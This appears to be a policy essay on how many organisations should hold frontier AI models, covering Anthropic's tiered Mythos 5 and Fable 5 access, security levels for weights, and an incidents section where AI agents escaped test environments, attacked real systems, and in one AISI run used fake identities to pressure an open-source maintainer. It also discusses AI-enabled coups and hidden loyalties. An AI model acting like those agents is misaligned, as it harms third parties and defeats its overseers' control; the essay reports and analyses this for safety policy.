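| 26 June to 1 July | Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back, then the public got Fable 5 back |
| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, without direct access to the model |
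| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that on 1 September Anthropic again split its new models by access, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### What defenders did with the time

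Six weeks after the launch, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Human experts had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Meanwhile, companies working on their own code had used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

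Open-source software, then, was short of people to repair flaws, not of a model to find them. Most of what Anthropic offered in April was use of its model, and only $4 million went to open-source security organisations in cash. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source security, some of it for writing and automating repairs.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the project "a fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched. AISI's tests are evidence against the second claim, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The complaint about patching is fairer, though Anthropic was still early in the 90 days that finders customarily wait before disclosing a flaw. Outsiders also have trouble tracking the repairs.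 VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the list only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when each finding became public.

The head start was short. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the restricted launch. It was Anthropic's first model of this class for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Open-weight models caught up between September and November by the tests described earlier. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A head start of two to seven months helps a browser maker that can repair its software in weeks, but it is of little use to a waterworks whose software has gone unrepaired for decades.

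By June, OpenAI was using a similar two-tier system, vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview on its own judgement, but the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Within three months of the Mythos announcement, officials were helping to decide who could use the strongest models.

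### Possessing the weights and using the model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic could therefore go from serving a few hundred organisations to offering a product for hundreds of millions of people without giving any of them the weights. The number of holders depends on whether the risk comes from having the weights or from using the model.

| Position | Who is in it | Main risks | Can the developer intervene? |
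|---|---|---|---|
| Possesses the weights | Anthropic, and presumably the cloud companies that serve the model | Theft, misuse by insiders, accidents in testing, abuse of power | Not once somebody has stolen a copy |
| Uses the model with few safeguards | Glasswing partners and official testers | Leaked access, a malicious employee, an AI agent that exceeds its task | Yes, if it notices |
| Uses the model with strong safeguards | Fable 5 customers | Tricks that get past the safeguards | Yes, if it notices |
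| Receives only results | Customers whose code Mythos 5 scans | Faulty repairs, little deliberate misuse | Yes |

Anthropic explains the last arrangement by saying that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a security alert or a suggested patch cannot ask the model for an attack. Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear explosions on similar terms. There is much more demand for software repairs than there was for those explosions.

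### Leaks, theft and security levels

A few people in a private chat group reportedly began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

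The formula for independent holders supports Lindner on this point. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak that year is over 99%. With 50 people, it is about 5%. Project Glasswing was closer to the first case, even though it included only about 50 organisations. Lindner's further conclusion that China must already have broken in goes well beyond the evidence, because a contractor's access shows little about what a foreign spy could reach.

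The chat group had access to the model, which Anthropic could cut off. Stolen weights are a more serious loss because nobody can recall them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND proposed five levels of security, defined by the attackers each should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for an easy target
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
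5. the highest-priority operations of those agencies

The 2025 plan to deny AI to rogue actors recommends roughly the third level. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching the fifth would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Anthropic decided in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company also reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Limits on outgoing data work well for weights because the files are so large. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take three hours at a gigabit a second but 130 days at a megabit a second, which would give somebody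 a good chance of noticing.

How much a theft matters depends on what the thief wants. A criminal who stole Mythos 5 in June to break into companies would have started about five months sooner than by waiting for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rival developer would gain more, because it could use the stolen model to train its next one.

### Accidents among careful holders

In July and August 2026, three organisations that put unusual effort into AI safety disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real targets during tests. OpenAI, the first to report, said on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

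Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

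The third disclosure came from a government tester. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so these rates don't apply to ordinary customers.

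Limiting the number of holders does little to prevent accidents like these, because exposure grows with the number of runs as well as the number of organisations. Anthropic's rate was about one run in 23,500, so a single company that carries out 100,000 tests at that rate should expect about four such runs. The failures were also far from independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation, and all six took place in one outside testing firm's environment. This is somewhat encouraging, since correcting one faulty set-up can remove many failures at once.

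The models in these incidents were being tested with their usual safeguards reduced. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that government review of new releases fails to address some of the most serious future risks, which may come from companies' internal use of models. A company that has the only copy of a model and never sells access to it could still cause an accident.

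### The case against having so few holders

Those who control a restricted capability also decide who benefits from it. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic favoured those whose failure would do the most damage. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack on the partner could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate early access, but it leaves out small companies and individual hospitals, which will face the same attackers later. Fable 5 is only a partial substitute, because Anthropic set its filters to block many harmless security requests as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

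Having few suppliers also makes it easy for a government to cut everyone off. The US order to suspend access to Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The public lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks. Mythos 5 returned a few days before Fable 5, to a group the Commerce Department called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026).

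The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify some software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If those results are right, the order deprived defenders of a tool while barely hindering attackers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that approval may have depended on good relations with officials at least as much as on safety.

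The same episode also shows a benefit of having rival developers. Researchers at another company found the weakness, and Anthropic could compare it with what other developers' models did. If Anthropic had been the only company with such technology, outsiders would have had much more trouble judging whether the government or the company was right.

A worse possibility is that a small group uses AI to take over a country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought point out that would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside a developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty before an army or a ministry adopts it. Restricting access worsens a third danger, that a group with exclusive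 access to the best systems for hacking, weapons design or strategy might overpower everyone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs a hundred people to obey and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all hundred obey is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only five people, the chance that all of them obey rises to 77%. One refusal can spoil a pause in AI development, but in a coup it protects everyone else, and automation removes most of the people who could refuse.

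A count of states or companies doesn't show how few people may be in control. The United States counts as one nuclear holder, and its president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The nuclear record doesn't make monopoly look safe either. The only nuclear attacks in war took place in August 1945, when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. They came at the end of a world war, so they are weak evidence about a peacetime monopoly, but there is very little other evidence.

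These arguments are much stronger for frontier capability than for a fixed capability such as making a known pathogen. A second company or country with frontier AI can expose the first one's mistakes and resist its demands, whereas a second terrorist group able to make smallpox doesn't restrain the first.

### Supervised access, outside evaluators and divided control

Supervised access is a good answer to the complaint that insiders choose who is protected. If Mythos 5 can repair a small company's code without following the company's instructions, there is less reason to exclude the company. But Anthropic still decides which services to offer and can withdraw them, so supervised access shares the model's benefits more than it shares control of the model.

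Outside evaluators can at least tell the public what a company is doing. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of its test incidents. METR gets wide access to transcripts, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Evaluation also carries risk. AISI was an outside evaluator when Mythos 5 acted against the open-source project, and Anthropic's incidents happened in a testing partner's environment. Each evaluator that works with the safeguards off is one more place where an accident can start. Safer test environments would reduce this risk, and it seems worth accepting, because without evaluators the public would depend on companies to report on themselves.

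Divided control means that no one person or organisation can act alone. American missile crews work under this rule, which stops a rogue officer but doesn't restrain the president. A developer could require two people to approve any use of a model without safeguards. If each independently approved 1% of harmful uses, both would approve 0.01% of them. But two employees who answer to the same chief executive are not independent, so one approval has to come from outside the company to protect against abuse by its leaders.

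Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run large-scale security work of this kind, but the access levels it introduced in October are still part of its own programme. Davidson and colleagues would go further and give several institutions access to powerful capabilities so that each could check the others. Hosted access could provide this without creating new copies of the weights, though it would add users who need monitoring.

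### Could a middling number of holders be safest?

If more holders bring more accidents and misuse while fewer holders bring more concentrated power, total risk might be lowest somewhere in between. Let a be the yearly risk of misuse or accident that each holder adds, and c the yearly risk that a sole holder abuses its power. Suppose the risk of abuse falls in proportion to the number of holders n, because they check one another. For small probabilities,

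total risk ≈ a × n + c/n

One more holder adds a risk of a and removes roughly c/n² of the risk of abuse. These two amounts are equal when n = √(c/a). The table gives the best whole number of holders for some invented values of a and c.

| Misuse or accident risk per holder (a) | Best n if c = 1% | Best n if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 |

The answer ranges from one to 22 under reasonable guesses, so nobody should base a policy on it. The assumption behind c/n is also doubtful. If a second holder provides most of the restraint, the best number is closer to two. If competition makes everyone careless, a rises with n and the best number falls. If holders can't restrain one another at all, as with terrorists who have pathogens, fewer is always better.

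Holders are useful as checks only if they can act independently. The five developers with the most compute are all American, and in June 2026 the US government restricted the newest models of two of them. They count as five holders when assessing the risk of accidents, but as a check on abuse of power by that government they may be little better than one. A company in another country would be a better check, but it could also increase racing and would add another set of weights to protect.

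Finding the minimum requires knowing the accident rate per run, how much competition raises it, and how much each additional independent holder restrains the rest. Companies could supply the accident rates, and Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs is a start. Estimating c is much harder, since nobody has yet used AI to seize a modern state. One could still ask how many people in a given company or government would have to cooperate, and whether any of them could refuse without losing their job. Adding the two risks together also involves a moral judgement, because it treats a lasting dictatorship and a pandemic as equally bad.

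The best number may also differ for each position in the table of access. There could be few copies of the weights, several independent bodies that can refuse a dangerous use, and millions of people who receive repairs or advice. Anthropic has kept the number of copies small and is providing results to more people. The outside power to refuse is the least developed of the three. In 2026 it consisted mainly of a government that could shut down a model in an evening without explaining why.
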